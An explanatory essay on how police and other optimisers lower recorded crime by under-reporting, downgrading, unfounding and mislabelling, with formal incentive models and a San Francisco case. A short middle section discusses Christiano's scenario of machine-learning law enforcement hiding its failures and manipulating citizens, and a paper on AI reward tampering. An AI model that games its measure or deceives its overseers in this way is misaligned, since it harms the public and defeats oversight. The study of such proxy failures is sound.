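# How optimisers lower measured crime by changing what is recorded

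## How an incident becomes a crime statistic

Crime statistics count criminal incidents, usually by offence, place and year. The most familiar series is police-recorded crime, which counts the offences that police forces record under common rules. Governments use such figures to describe how much crime a country suffers and to judge the people who have promised to reduce it. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974) describes how using them to judge these people became more important in the United States during the 1960s, when "crime in the streets" was a major political issue. In his 1968 campaign, Richard Nixon proposed to make Washington, D.C., a national laboratory for his anti-crime policies, and crime statistics were to measure the result.

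A recorded crime figure can fall because fewer people are robbed or assaulted, or because a smaller share of robberies and assaults is recorded. It is often hard to tell which has happened from the published table alone, and the difference matters when an optimiser gains from a lower number. An optimiser is a person, organisation or program that searches for actions that improve a given score. Harm is the injury and loss that crime causes, whether or not anyone records it. Measured crime is the number of incidents in the published figure. It is a proxy for harm, meaning a quantity people can count in place of the one they care about.

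In the documented cases, the optimisers who changed crime records were people, mostly police officers and their commanders. The version with an AI system began as a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

### From the street to the police log

Suppose a man pushes a woman against a wall as she walks home, takes her phone and runs. The incident appears in a published table only after it has been reported, recorded, classified and counted, a series of steps called the recording process. The rules below are mostly those of England and Wales, with some American comparisons.

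First, somebody has to notice the crime. A robbery victim is there when it happens, but a padded invoice may go unnoticed for years, and nobody knows how many crimes only the offender ever saw. Then somebody has to tell the police, and at this stage the count depends on the victim. Seidman and Couzens cite a 1967 national survey which indicated that victims never reported about a third of robberies and two-thirds of burglaries. The seriousness of the offence influences reporting most, according to the research summarised in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (Cohen and Felson, 1979). An incident in which someone is shoved and loses a phone is therefore less likely to be reported than a stabbing.

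Recorded crime also depends on public trust in the police. Ramsey Clark, a former US Attorney General, argued that better police learn of more of the crimes that people commit, so a force can raise its own recorded crime by doing its job well. A rise in the official rate can also lead to a further rise, because press coverage of the first makes people more willing to call the police.

Once the woman telephones, the police control what happens next. *Crime recording process*, a guide by HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police and fire services in England and Wales, sets out the procedure. Staff must register every report on an auditable system, whether or not it concerns a crime. They give the incident an opening code for its nature and, when they close it, a closing code from a national list. The two codes may differ. For example, a call about a person who has collapsed in the street can open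 as "public safety and welfare" and close as a violent crime. The log is useful for later comparing what callers said with what the police recorded, but it is incomplete because some forces let staff enter an obvious crime straight into the crime system without opening an incident.

### From the log to the published table

An officer then decides whether the incident is a crime. For offences against an identified victim, the officer decides on the balance of probability. The incident counts as a crime if the circumstances the victim reports amount to a crime in law and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. In most cases, the victim's belief that a crime occurred is enough. Police must not refuse to record a crime because the victim declines to give personal details, does not want to take the matter further, or cannot prove the allegation. The force must record the crime within 24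 hours of the officer's decision.

Research on American policing, reviewed by Seidman and Couzens, found that in practice an officer's choice between filing a formal report and handling the matter informally also varied with factors such as the complainant's social class and deference to the officer.

Classification comes next, and for a street robbery it depends on force. The Home Office's *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025) give robbery of personal property and theft from the person separate codes. If an officer writes "he took her phone and ran" instead of "he pushed her against a wall and took her phone", the report describes a theft rather than a robbery, even though nothing in it is false.

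The distinction between offence types matters more when only some of them, the headline categories, count towards the figure used to judge performance. The FBI's Crime Index, which dominated American debate when Seidman and Couzens wrote, had seven: murder, forcible rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, car theft, and larceny (theft without force or fraud) of goods worth $50 or more. An FBI handbook of the time treated a purse-snatching as robbery only if the thief used more force than he needed to get the purse. If an officer judged that he had not, the offence became a larceny, and valuing the goods at $49 then kept it out of the Index. An officer could also ignore the intent behind an attempted robbery and record it as a simple assault, which was outside the Index too.

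Downgrading means classifying an incident as a less serious offence than the facts support. Seidman and Couzens thought robbery was harder to downgrade than burglary or larceny, because the victim was a witness and might take an interest in how police recorded the crime, but they still thought it possible. A Baltimore newspaper had described a police report that classified a robbery as a simple larceny and listed the victim as uninjured. According to the victim, the robber had hit him repeatedly in the face, and he was still wearing a bloodstained bandage when the officer interviewed him.

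Headline categories change with politics. The British government now follows knife-enabled robbery closely, and the Home Office's *Police recorded knife enabled robbery offences methodology note* covers quarterly figures for seven police forces that together accounted for 70% of such offences in the year to June 2024. If the man in the example had shown a knife, the incident would appear in those figures only if the officer mentioned the knife.

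Counting rules then determine how many crimes the police should record. If the man had robbed two friends walking together, the rules would require two crimes, one for each victim. If he had instead broken into a house, found the car keys and driven off in the car, they would require only one, provided he acted alone and everything he took belonged to one victim. A court could still convict him of both the burglary and the theft of the car.

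Police can also remove a crime after recording it. In the United States, they "unfound" a report when they close it because they have decided that the alleged crime did not occur. In England and Wales, they "cancel" the crime, and the main ground for doing so is additional verifiable information that no crime took place. Doubt is not enough, so if officers remain unclear whether a rape occurred, the record should stay open. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Crime Recording Standard* for 2026 to 2027 uses the term "No Crime" for the same outcome and requires additional "credible" information, which seems a slightly looser test.

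Each police force in England and Wales has a crime registrar, who makes the final decision in audits on whether to record or cancel a crime and who must be outside the operational chain of command. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, also checks forces against the Home Office standards, and its report *How effectively do police record crime* is based on those inspections. In a re-check audit, independent reviewers reclassify a sample of records to estimate how many are wrong.

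Chief constables must by law send their crime figures to the Home Secretary. The process ends with a statistical bulletin, such as the one the Office for National Statistics published for the year to March 2026, which includes a section on robbery (ONS, 2026). Seidman and Couzens divided the American version of this process into seven stages and observed that, ideally, only changes at the first stage, the event itself, would change the final number. In practice, every stage in between can also change it, and the police control most of those stages.

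Separating the registrar from operational command prevents commanders from keeping the numbers they are judged by. New York's police department used a system called CompStat to track crime and hold its commanders to account for it. According to a podcast quoted on the data blog FlowingData, those commanders were also in charge of keeping the numbers, and some refused to take reports from victims, wrote down something other than what had happened, or threw the paperwork away.

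### Asking the victims instead

The other main measure is the victim survey, which asks a sample of the public what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told anyone. Police commands don't directly control the answers, so the survey provides a check on the recorded figure. Researchers learned from these surveys that many robberies and burglaries went unreported.

Surveys also have gaps. They cannot interview murder victims, respondents forget or misdate crimes, and a national sample usually includes too few people from any one police district to judge its commander reliably. Household surveys also miss crimes against businesses, for which the ONS user guide to the official statistics refers readers to a separate Commercial Victimisation Survey. Survey and police figures can therefore diverge even when nobody has manipulated the records.

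### Goodhart and Campbell

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated a general version of the problem in 1975, when writing about money. The Bank had found a stable statistical relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and had begun to use it in making policy. Within a couple of years the relation broke down. Goodhart remarked that a regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). This could happen without anyone falsifying anything, because the policy changed how banks behaved and the relation had depended on their earlier behaviour.

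The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned in *Reforms as experiments* (Campbell, 1969), in a passage that Seidman and Couzens quote, that public use of records as social indicators would lead to politically motivated changes in how officials kept them. He suggested that most officials prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control, because they have promised improvements that are difficult to achieve. Campbell's law comes from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a paper he first presented in 1974. It states that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

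Crime figures were among Donald Campbell's main examples, and he called crime rates in general "very corruptible indicators". One case concerned clearance rates, the share of crimes that the police solve. Detectives could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Such deals distort justice as well as the clearance rate, which illustrates the second half of Campbell's law, that using an indicator to make decisions tends to corrupt the process it is meant to monitor.

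Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. He treated it as well documented that the main effect of Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime rate, but Seidman and Couzens, whom he cited, concluded in their published article only that downgrading explained at least part of the fall in Washington's figures.

Manheim and Garrabrant later sorted such failures by mechanism. Write *G* for the goal and *M* for the metric. In what they call metric manipulation, somebody sets *M* directly and leaves *G* where it was, as when a teacher alters grades and no pupil learns anything more. Incentives bring this about at one remove. An authority that can observe only *M* rewards an agent for it, so the agent's goal changes from its original goal to

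original goal + *M*.

The agent then looks for anything that raises *M*. If it finds another cause, *Y*, that the authority overlooked or assumed was constant, it can change *Y* and collect the reward without improving *G*. For a police command, *M* is a low crime count, and *Y* might be how its officers value stolen goods.

### Reported crimes and prevented crimes

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay about machine learning, contrasts goals that are easy to measure with related goals that are not. One of its pairs is "reducing reported crimes, vs. actually preventing crime". Christiano argues that trial and error favours the measurable goals. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no quick score to improve and needs to understand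 what would count as helping. Machine learning, he argues, widens this advantage because it can try a huge number of strategies and search over far more possible actions than people could.

He then described where this might lead. Law enforcement would reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding information about its own failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. This scenario goes further than the Baltimore larceny report because the optimiser distorts the public's survey answers as well as the police files, so a survey would no longer be an independent check.

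None of this is evidence that a machine has done it. Christiano reported no cases or experiments, and he wrote that none of his concerns was new. He also granted that people would for a while spot bad proxies, improve them and forbid the worst abuses. He was pessimistic because he thought the system would eventually become too complex for people to make these corrections by reasoning, and that making them would then itself require trial and error against some easily measured objective. One can accept the contrast between reported and prevented crime and still doubt that claim. A wider search might find better ways of preventing crime as well as ways of changing what is recorded, and which it finds first depends on which takes less effort.

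### Three ways for the figure to part from the harm

Measurement tampering means changing how something is recorded so that the measure improves but the outcome it stands for does not. In the Washington thefts, for example, a reporter found police records that valued stolen goods at about $49, though in some cases the insurer had paid the victim several hundred dollars more. Each such undervaluation removed one theft from the Index without reducing the victim's loss.

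An optimiser can also pursue a poor proxy without altering the records. The Crime Index left out embezzlement, forgery and fraud, and added up its offences without weighting them, so a murder counted as much as a $50 theft. A department might move its detectives from fraud to car theft because only car theft counts. Car theft might really fall, and a re-check audit would find nothing to correct in the files, but victims of fraud would be worse off. The remedy for this is to choose a better measure or use several, whereas the remedy for tampering is to have someone inspect the records.

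An honest change of definition or procedure can move the figure just as much. Recorded larcenies in Chicago went from about 10,000 a year to about 30,000 when Orlando Wilson, who was reforming the city's police, changed the bookkeeping. A reader who didn't know this would have thought thefts had tripled. Disclosure lets readers allow for such a break. The Home Office (2013) keeps a public log of revisions to its recording rules, down to single deleted references, and ONS attached a dated notice to its 2026 bulletin when it corrected two years of estimates for repeated harassment. In the period that Seidman and Couzens studied, American police departments announced some changes of procedure, which the FBI then noted in its quarterly reports, but they kept quiet about others and vigorously denied still others.

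## Why changing the record can be cheaper than preventing harm

One can write a published crime figure as four numbers multiplied together:

*M* = *H* × *q* × *r* × *c*

*M* is measured crime, and *H* is the number of incidents, which stands in for harm. People report a share *q* of incidents to the police. The police record and keep a share *r* of those reports as crimes, and they place a share *c* of those records in a headline category.

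Suppose a city has 10,000 incidents a year. Victims report half of them, the police record 90% of the reports, and 80% of the records go into headline categories. The published figure is then 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 3,600.

*M* is the product of these numbers, so a 10% cut in any one of them lowers *M* by 10%. *M* falls to 3,240 if the police prevent 1,000 incidents, but also if the number of incidents stays the same and *q* drops from 0.5 to 0.45. An optimiser scored only on *M* has no reason to favour prevention and will reduce whichever factor is easiest to change.

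Reclassifying a record also lowers the published figure, *M*, by more than preventing an incident does, because only 36 of every 100 incidents in this city reach that figure. Each incident the police prevent lowers *M* by 0.36 on average, while each headline record an officer moves to a minor category lowers it by one. Reclassifying 360 records therefore lowers *M* as much as preventing 1,000 incidents. Prevention takes time and may fail, whereas an officer can change a code in a moment.

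Small cuts to *q*, *r* and *c* compound. If each falls by 10% while incidents rise by 5%, *M* is 10,500 × 0.45 × 0.81 × 0.72, or about 2,756, and the city can announce a 23% fall in crime after a year with 500 more incidents. With those three cuts, incidents could rise by 37% before *M* returned to 3,600.

Real shares can be much lower than these. *The unintended consequences of accountability* (Ahmed, Latif and Vyborny, 2021) compares the reports that receptionists logged at police stations in Lahore, Pakistan, with the crimes that officers then registered. Officers did not register 74% of the violent-crime reports, although the law required them to, so *r* for violent crime was about 0.26. After an election changed the governing party, officers registered fewer crimes in areas that had become more aligned with the government, where politicians could put more pressure on the police. The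 estimated drop was 6% for an area with an average increase in alignment. Better prevention is unlikely to explain the drop, because a logged report also became less likely to lead to a registered crime, and neither staffing nor response times changed.

The formula ignores severity. A stabbing and a stolen bicycle each add one to *H*, so *M* could rise even if a force prevented ten stabbings, provided bicycle thefts rose by twenty. The formula also treats its factors as independent, but people whose reports the police ignore may stop calling, so a cut in *r* this year can lower *q* the next. If good policing raises *q*, as Ramsey Clark argued it would, *M* will not reflect all of its success.

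### A path that avoids the harm

Tampering is possible when an action can affect *M* other than through *H*. A patrol that deters a robber changes *M* by changing *H*. Telling officers to record low values for stolen goods changes *M* through *c*, without changing *H*.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to AI agents that choose actions to earn a numerical reward. It represents the agent's decision, the state of the world and the reward as points, with arrows for possible causal influences. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if that thing lies on a directed path from the decision to the reward. Even then, tampering with it may not help the agent, since an arrow shows only that one thing can depend on another. The paper also distinguishes tampering with the rule that computes the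 reward from tampering with the information the rule receives. A police chief who got burglary removed from the list of headline categories would be tampering with the rule, while an officer who recorded a burglary as vandalism would be tampering with the information.

Changing *M* through a side path isn't always tampering. For example, a campaign that persuades more rape victims to come forward raises *q* and *M* without changing *H*, and few people would object to it.

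Whether an optimiser changes the record or prevents harm depends on how much effort each takes. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who change their behaviour because a rule will score them. They call a change "gaming" if it raises the score without improving the underlying outcome, and "improvement" if it raises both. In one of their examples, *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *Z*, and the rule rewards only *Z*. A person could raise *Z* directly without improving *Y*, the outcome that matters. But if raising *X* and *Z* together takes less effort than raising *Z* alone, the person will raise both, and *Y* will improve even though the rule doesn't reward it. By the same reasoning, rewarding a low *M* can lead to real prevention where preventing harm is easy or falsifying records is hard.

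Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that leads to improvement is at least as hard as finding out which features cause the outcome. A mayor who wants a target that makes the police prevent crime would first have to know which police actions prevent it.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which pressure on a proxy breaks its link with the goal:

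- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the best score also selects for luck. The precinct with the year's lowest robbery count probably had some good fortune as well as good policing.
- **Extremal:** the proxy reaches values at which the usual relation no longer holds. A fall from 500 recorded burglaries to 450 may well be real, but a fall to five suggests that something has happened to the recording.
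- **Causal:** the person relying on the proxy intervenes and changes how it relates to the goal. A mayor might close police front desks to save money and then take the drop in reports for a drop in crime.
- **Adversarial:** somebody else, with different goals, causes the break.

A police command that falsifies its count because its superiors reward a low one falls into the adversarial category, although its method, metric manipulation, is causal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variety a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The classification affects the choice of remedy, because averaging over several years deals with luck but does little about a commander who can falsify several years of counts.

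A target on *M* need not leave people worse off. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines when maximising a proxy lowers what people care about. In his example, true value is happiness plus beauty, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only happiness. A society that starts with 3 units of each and maximises happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so its total falls from 6 to about 4.25. A society that starts with 2 units of each ends at the same point, so its total rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

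Neth argues that a proxy eventually does damage if it omits something that already matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. On that view, a force with careful records and good support for victims has a lot to lose from a crude target, while a force that was doing very little might improve under one. Neth's result does not establish how soon the damage would begin.

### Why officers who want to help may still misdirect their effort

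Officers don't have to be corrupt for this to happen. In *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (2020), the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse built a model in which the officer and the supervisor can both prefer the work that best serves the public, yet the officer still does something else.

The officer has three options. One is to shirk. Another is long-term work, such as cultivating informants or investigating a complicated case, which succeeds with probability *p*. The third is "guaranteed" work, which reliably produces something to show, such as arrests for minor drug offences. The supervisor checks with probability *m* and imposes a penalty *z* on an officer who has nothing to show. Write *S*, *L* and *G* for what the three options are worth to the officer when nobody checks. With checks, the expected payoffs are:

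- shirking: *S* − *mz*
- long-term work: *L* − (1 − *p*)*mz*
- guaranteed work: *G*

The term (1 − *p*)*mz* is there because an investigation that has stalled looks, to a supervisor, exactly like an officer who has been asleep. The officer therefore chooses long-term over guaranteed work only if

*L* − *G* > (1 − *p*)*mz*.

Suppose *S* = 11, *L* = 10, *G* = 7, *z* = 10, and half of long-term projects succeed. The payoffs at three levels of checking are then:

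| Chance of a check | Shirking | Long-term work | Guaranteed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 40% | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 80% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

With few checks this officer shirks, with a moderate number he investigates, and with many he makes minor arrests. If only one investigation in five succeeded and the other values stayed the same, no level of checking would make investigating his best choice. As checks increased, he would go straight from shirking to the guaranteed work of making minor arrests.

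An officer who shares the public's aims has a high *L*, but this helps only up to a point. An officer who values both kinds of work equally when nobody checks (*L* = *G*) switches to guaranteed work as soon as there is any checking, unless long-term work is certain to succeed.

Eckhouse, who also tested the model on data from American cities, counts data manipulation as a form of guaranteed work. It reliably improves the numbers in time for the next CompStat meeting, and if a newspaper or government inquiry exposes it, that usually happens long afterwards. Officers are more tempted to manipulate data when supervisors judge them on outcomes they only partly control, such as the crime rate.

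Her model is less informative about how many officers would falsify records. It puts an honest arrest for drug possession and a doctored robbery report in the same category, with no penalty for either. Many people would make the arrest but refuse to doctor the report. A lower *G* for falsification could represent their reluctance, but someone would have to measure how much lower it should be.

### When part of the job cannot be measured

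Eckhouse's result depends on uncertainty about whether good work will succeed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reached a related conclusion by assuming only that part of the job is hard to measure. Their leading example was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the tests covered. Some teachers went further. In 1989, one in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

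In the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer cannot. How burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, and the worker will put in some effort for a fixed wage. The worker doesn't mind how that effort is divided, so divides it as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, effort on that task earns more than effort on the other, so the worker stops doing the unmeasured task. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best by paying no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

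That is an extreme case. More generally, the best bonus for the measured task (task 1) depends on the quantity

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of extra effort on that same task. The bonus should be smaller when the tasks compete for the worker's attention (*C*₁₂ is positive) and larger when doing one makes the other easier (*C*₁₂ is negative).

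A precinct commander's measured task is keeping *M* down, and the unmeasured ones include recording crime accurately and looking after victims. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who manipulate the measure itself, such as accounting figures. They note that if manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weaken the incentive until the waste it causes balances the honest work it encourages.

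They also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to someone else. England and Wales do something similar by keeping the crime registrar outside the operational chain of command.

The two models give different advice about how closely to watch the police because they assume different things about what officers would do if nobody measured their work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage works because workers will do a reasonable amount even when their pay doesn't depend on it. In Eckhouse's model, officers would rather shirk, and Eckhouse points out that New York police have a slang word, "cooping", for sleeping on duty.

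### When tampering does not pay

A commander who considers falsifying a record can expect some gain from it and some chance of punishment. Adamson and Rentschler (2021), in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, provide a simple way to write the second part. In their model, an officer's superiors review each case with probability *θ* and impose a penalty *P* if he arrested an innocent person, so the reprimand he expects for a wrongful arrest is *θP*. The same product works for false records if *θ* is the chance that somebody catches one. The expected profit from a false record is the gain minus *θP*, so tampering does not pay when

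*θP* > gain.

If reviewers catch one false record in fifty, the penalty has to be more than fifty times the gain.

At that rate, a commander who altered 360 files could expect reviewers to catch about seven, and almost certainly at least one. But seven wrong codes in a year look like ordinary mistakes, and the penalty for those is likely to be small. The chance of detection also depends on what the reviewer can see. If the file on a robbery reads "he took her phone and ran", a reviewer who has only the file will agree that it was a theft, so checking more files won't help unless somebody also rings the victim. A penalty that arrives years later, when the commander may have been promoted or retired, also deters less than one that arrives next month.

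Evidence from South Asia suggests that raising *θ* works. Ahmed and colleagues found that registered crimes rose by about a third when Lahore's police stations adopted the database that logged each report on arrival. They also cite an experiment in Rajasthan, India, where the threat of random visits by people posing as victims made police register more complaints. Placing community observers in police stations had no similar effect.

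Raising *P* also has drawbacks. In Adamson and Rentschler's model, an officer divides his time between patrolling and investigating, and earns a bonus for each case that ends in a punishment. If the penalty for wrongful arrest is very heavy, he investigates at length and patrols less, which benefits thieves. If it is very light, he patrols more, interrupts more thefts and closes more cases. But he also punishes the wrong person more often, so thieves have less to fear. Crime can then rise while the clearance rate improves, even though nobody has altered a file. A severe penalty for recording errors might similarly keep officers at their desks. The other way to satisfy the condition is to reduce the gain, by making a commander's career depend less on *M*.

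### How false figures add to the harm

Under-recording crime can increase it, because police forces use their own figures to decide where to send officers. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 incidents. One records them accurately and reports 3,600 crimes. The other has cut *q*, *r* and *c* by 10% each and reports 2,624. A chief who allocates 100 patrol cars in proportion to recorded crime will send 58 to the first district and 42 to the second, though both need the same number. The second district will then have more crime than it would under an equal split, which gives its commander more incidents to hide. The first will have less, but if each additional car prevents less crime than the one before, this reduction will be smaller than the increase in the second district, and the city as a whole will have more crime.

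Misclassified records can also keep detectives from noticing that one person committed several crimes. Eckhouse recounts a series of sexual assaults in one New York neighbourhood in 2002. Police, under pressure to show weekly reductions in crime, recorded the attacks as criminal trespass or other misdemeanours. Over two months the attacker grew bolder. Nobody connected the cases until after his arrest, when he confessed and a detective searched the precinct's past complaints for them.

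Failing to record a crime can harm the victim more directly. In Lahore, police can't investigate a crime, arrest anyone or bring a case to court until an officer has registered the crime, so refusing to register it lowers the crime figures and also ends the victim's case. Ahmed and colleagues found that political pressure reduced registration most in the poorer parts of the city.

Trying to improve crime figures can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the crime. Adamson and Rentschler quote a *Miami Herald* report in which an officer described instructions to arrest black people with a criminal record and pin unsolved burglaries on them. He told an internal inquiry that the aim was a 100% clearance rate.

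Eckhouse argues that people who cannot get help from the police after a violent crime may retaliate instead, which raises *H*. They also have less reason to report the next crime, which lowers *q*, so the published figure may improve as their situation gets worse.

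## How forms, categories and counting rules change the count

To lower *M* without preventing any crime, an optimiser has to reduce *q*, the share of incidents that victims report, *r*, the share that police record and keep, or *c*, the share that is counted in a headline category. Police officers can do this in at least seven ways, which leave different traces and in some cases hardly any. The people who design forms and codes can lower the same three shares without asking any officer to write something false.

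### Seven ways to lower the count

The earliest chance to lower the count comes before any record exists. Mark (2021), in *An Excelsior woman was attacked with a knife*, reported a San Francisco couple's allegation that police had discouraged them from giving statements about the attack, and that a police representative had told them the District Attorney was unlikely to pursue the case. The forecast may have been sincere, and discouragement is hard to prove because an honest remark about the courts can have the same effect as a refusal to take a report. The value of *q* falls if a victim gives up before making a report, and *r* falls if she describes the attack but the officer writes nothing down. Neither case leaves a crime file, so the evidence has to come from the log of emergency calls, a hospital or the victim herself.

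Downgrading lowers *c*. According to *Congress Demands D.C. Crime Data Records* (mikethunderphillips, 2026), a self-published article, a whistleblower alleged that Washington police had reclassified assaults with a deadly weapon as "endangerment with a firearm". Supervisors who barely knew the facts had allegedly overruled the patrol officers who interviewed the witnesses. If a supervisor changes only the code, the patrol officer's narrative stays in the file, and anyone who reads both can see that they don't match. But when the officer who writes the narrative also does the downgrading, the file is consistent and only the victim can contradict it.

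Police can also lower the robbery count by recording one robbery as two lesser offences. Jason Johnson, a former deputy police commissioner in Baltimore, described how officers could split a robbery into an assault and a separate theft, which attract less attention. If officers split 100 of a city's 1,000 robberies, the robbery figure falls by 10% and the city gains 100 records. Whether *M* falls depends on which categories the headline figure includes. Under the old Crime Index, splitting a robbery into a simple assault and a $60 larceny left the total unchanged, because the larceny replaced the robbery as an Index crime. If the larceny was $40, neither offence counted. The evidence of a split is a pair of records with the same victim, place and time.

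Valuing stolen goods below a threshold also lowers *c*, as with the $49 valuations in Washington. An insurance claim may contradict a single valuation, and many such valuations produce a cluster just below the threshold. The method works only while the threshold affects the figure. Washington's daily crime report now includes both felony and misdemeanour thefts, according to a news report quoted by the commentary site Hot Air, so an officer there gains little by valuing a stolen bicycle $20 lower. The thefts that internal investigators recently examined there had allegedly been recorded as a different offence.

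Merging lowers *r* by putting several crimes into one record. If a thief breaks into five parked cars in one night and an officer writes a single report for the street, four crimes are left out of the count even though all five owners spoke to the police. Counting rules permit some merging, such as when a burglar finds the car keys and steals the car, so a reviewer has to know the rule before calling a merged record an error. The reviewer can often separate the crimes using the file if the officer named the owners or listed what each of them lost.

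Unfounding lowers *r* at a later stage. Common Dreams' *San Francisco Rape Kit Controversy Will Have Chilling Repercussions* (2022) repeats figures from a 2016 BuzzFeed investigation, which found that police had classed 30% of rapes as unfounded in Pittsburgh, 34% in Baltimore County and 54% in Oxnard, California. At those rates, for every 100 reports, Pittsburgh would publish 70 rapes and Oxnard 46, about a third fewer. BuzzFeed found that departments often closed cases this way without investigating, or because they believed the victim hadn't fought back hard enough. The rates don't show how many of the decisions were wrong, and Baltimore County police defended theirs. Still, false reports would have to be nearly twice as common in Oxnard as in Pittsburgh to explain the gap. Police have to file each decision to unfound a report, so outsiders can at least count the decisions.

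An officer can also keep a crime out of the count by filing the report under a non-criminal heading such as "suspicious person" or "lost property". The report is never recorded as a crime, so *r* falls, and the unfounding rate stays low because nobody has to cancel it later. The report still exists, but a reader of the crime tables has no reason to look for it under the wrong heading.

| Method | Effect on the records | Factor that falls | Trace that remains |
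|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging or refusing reports | No crime record exists | *q* or *r* | Emergency call, hospital record, victim's account |
| Downgrading | A lesser offence replaces a serious one | *c* | Narrative that doesn't fit the code, unless the officer shaded both |
| Splitting a robbery | An assault and a theft replace it | *c* | Two records with the same victim, place and time |
| Valuing property below a threshold | A theft leaves the headline category | *c* | Insurance claim, cluster of values just under the threshold |
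| Merging incidents | One record covers several crimes | *r* | Several victims or losses in one file |
| Unfounding | A recorded crime leaves the count | *r* | A decision on file, with or without an investigation behind it |
| Using a non-criminal label | The report never becomes a crime | *r* | Report under another heading, call code or medical examination that suggests a crime |

An officer can do any of these things by mistake or because a rule is badly written. The trace may show that the count is wrong but give little evidence of why, as in a recent San Francisco case.

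### San Francisco's "suspicious act towards female"

On 1 December 2026 the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, published an investigation of the label "suspicious act towards female", which city police put on incident reports. Its reporter, Anya Schultz, said in KALW's *San Francisco police have been designating cases that look like rape* (2026) that victims who had reported sexual assaults found the label when they obtained their police reports. The Standard counted more than 3,300 uses since 2003, according to the passages of its article that Hot Air reproduces. Officers have used the label about every other day over the past five years.

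In January 2024, a 58-year-old woman told two police officers that she had been drinking with friends and remembered little of the night. She said she had woken in a friend's living room with her trousers and underwear removed and a man she barely knew lying across the room. She had a forensic examination at a hospital, and a witness told police he had seen the man touching her. When she asked for a copy of the report nearly two years later, the only incident type on it was "suspicious act towards female".

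The department's system files the label under "suspicious occurrence", along with suspicious vehicles and suspicious persons, and not among the 35 codes for rape and other sex offences, according to Focal News' *SFPD's 'Suspicious Act Towards Female' Label Buried Thousands of Sex Assault Reports* (2026), a local rewrite of the investigation. When a report has only this label, the department classifies it for the FBI in a catch-all category of lesser sex offences, such as indecent exposure. The department has to send reports in that category to the FBI only when police arrest someone. A rape with this label and no arrest therefore adds nothing to the national figures, while a correctly coded rape is counted whether or not police find a suspect.

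The number of rapes the label has hidden is unknown. The Standard found about 300 reports since 2015 that received this label after a dispatcher had sent officers to a sexual assault. Hot Air describes these as 300 suspected sexual assaults that police reclassified as a non-crime, which goes further than the article it quotes. A dispatcher works from the caller's first words, and the officer may learn at the scene that something else happened. Some of the reports may also have carried a second, criminal code, in which case the rape would still have counted.

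Even so, the 300 calls, about 25 a year, give a sense of scale. Suppose the department records 300 rapes in a year and clears 42 of them (14%), but 25 uncleared rapes are missing from the count. Including them would raise recorded rapes by 8% and lower the clearance rate to just under 13%. Nobody has claimed that all of the roughly 180 reports now given the label each year are hidden rapes, but if they were, the clearance rate would be below 9%.

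The department had reason to care about the clearance rate. CBS News' *SFPD faces scrutiny over low rape case solve rate* describes a hearing where city supervisors questioned the 14% rate, half the national rate and the lowest in any large California county. Police had also classed 78% of their 2025 rape cases as inactive, meaning open but no longer actively investigated. On the assumptions above, though, the label would have improved the clearance rate by only about a point, so it can't be the main reason anyone thought the rate was acceptable before.

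Police mostly defended the label. They told the Standard that officers use it when it may not be immediately clear what happened, and that the Special Victims Unit, which handles sex crimes and domestic violence, reviews every such report. Focal News' *SFPD Chief Admits Years of Noncompliance with State Strangulation Reporting Law* (2026) includes a fuller answer that the police chief, Derrick Lew, gave the day after the Standard's story. He said that many of the 3,300 reports also had other titles, but did not say how many. He said that some mentioned no sexual contact, and that officers had used the label for lewd comments, indecent exposure and people behaving suspiciously outside a home. He promised a review. He also said that detectives had investigated the January 2024 case as a sexual assault despite its label, and that an arrest warrant was on its way.

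His last point is plausible as an account of the paperwork. DataSF's *SFPD Incident Report*, the guide to the city's open data, explains that nobody can change an initial report once a supervisor has signed it, so later findings go into a supplemental report. Detectives could therefore have investigated the case as a rape while the first report kept its original title. The rule also makes a wrong title easy to leave in place, because correcting it takes another report.

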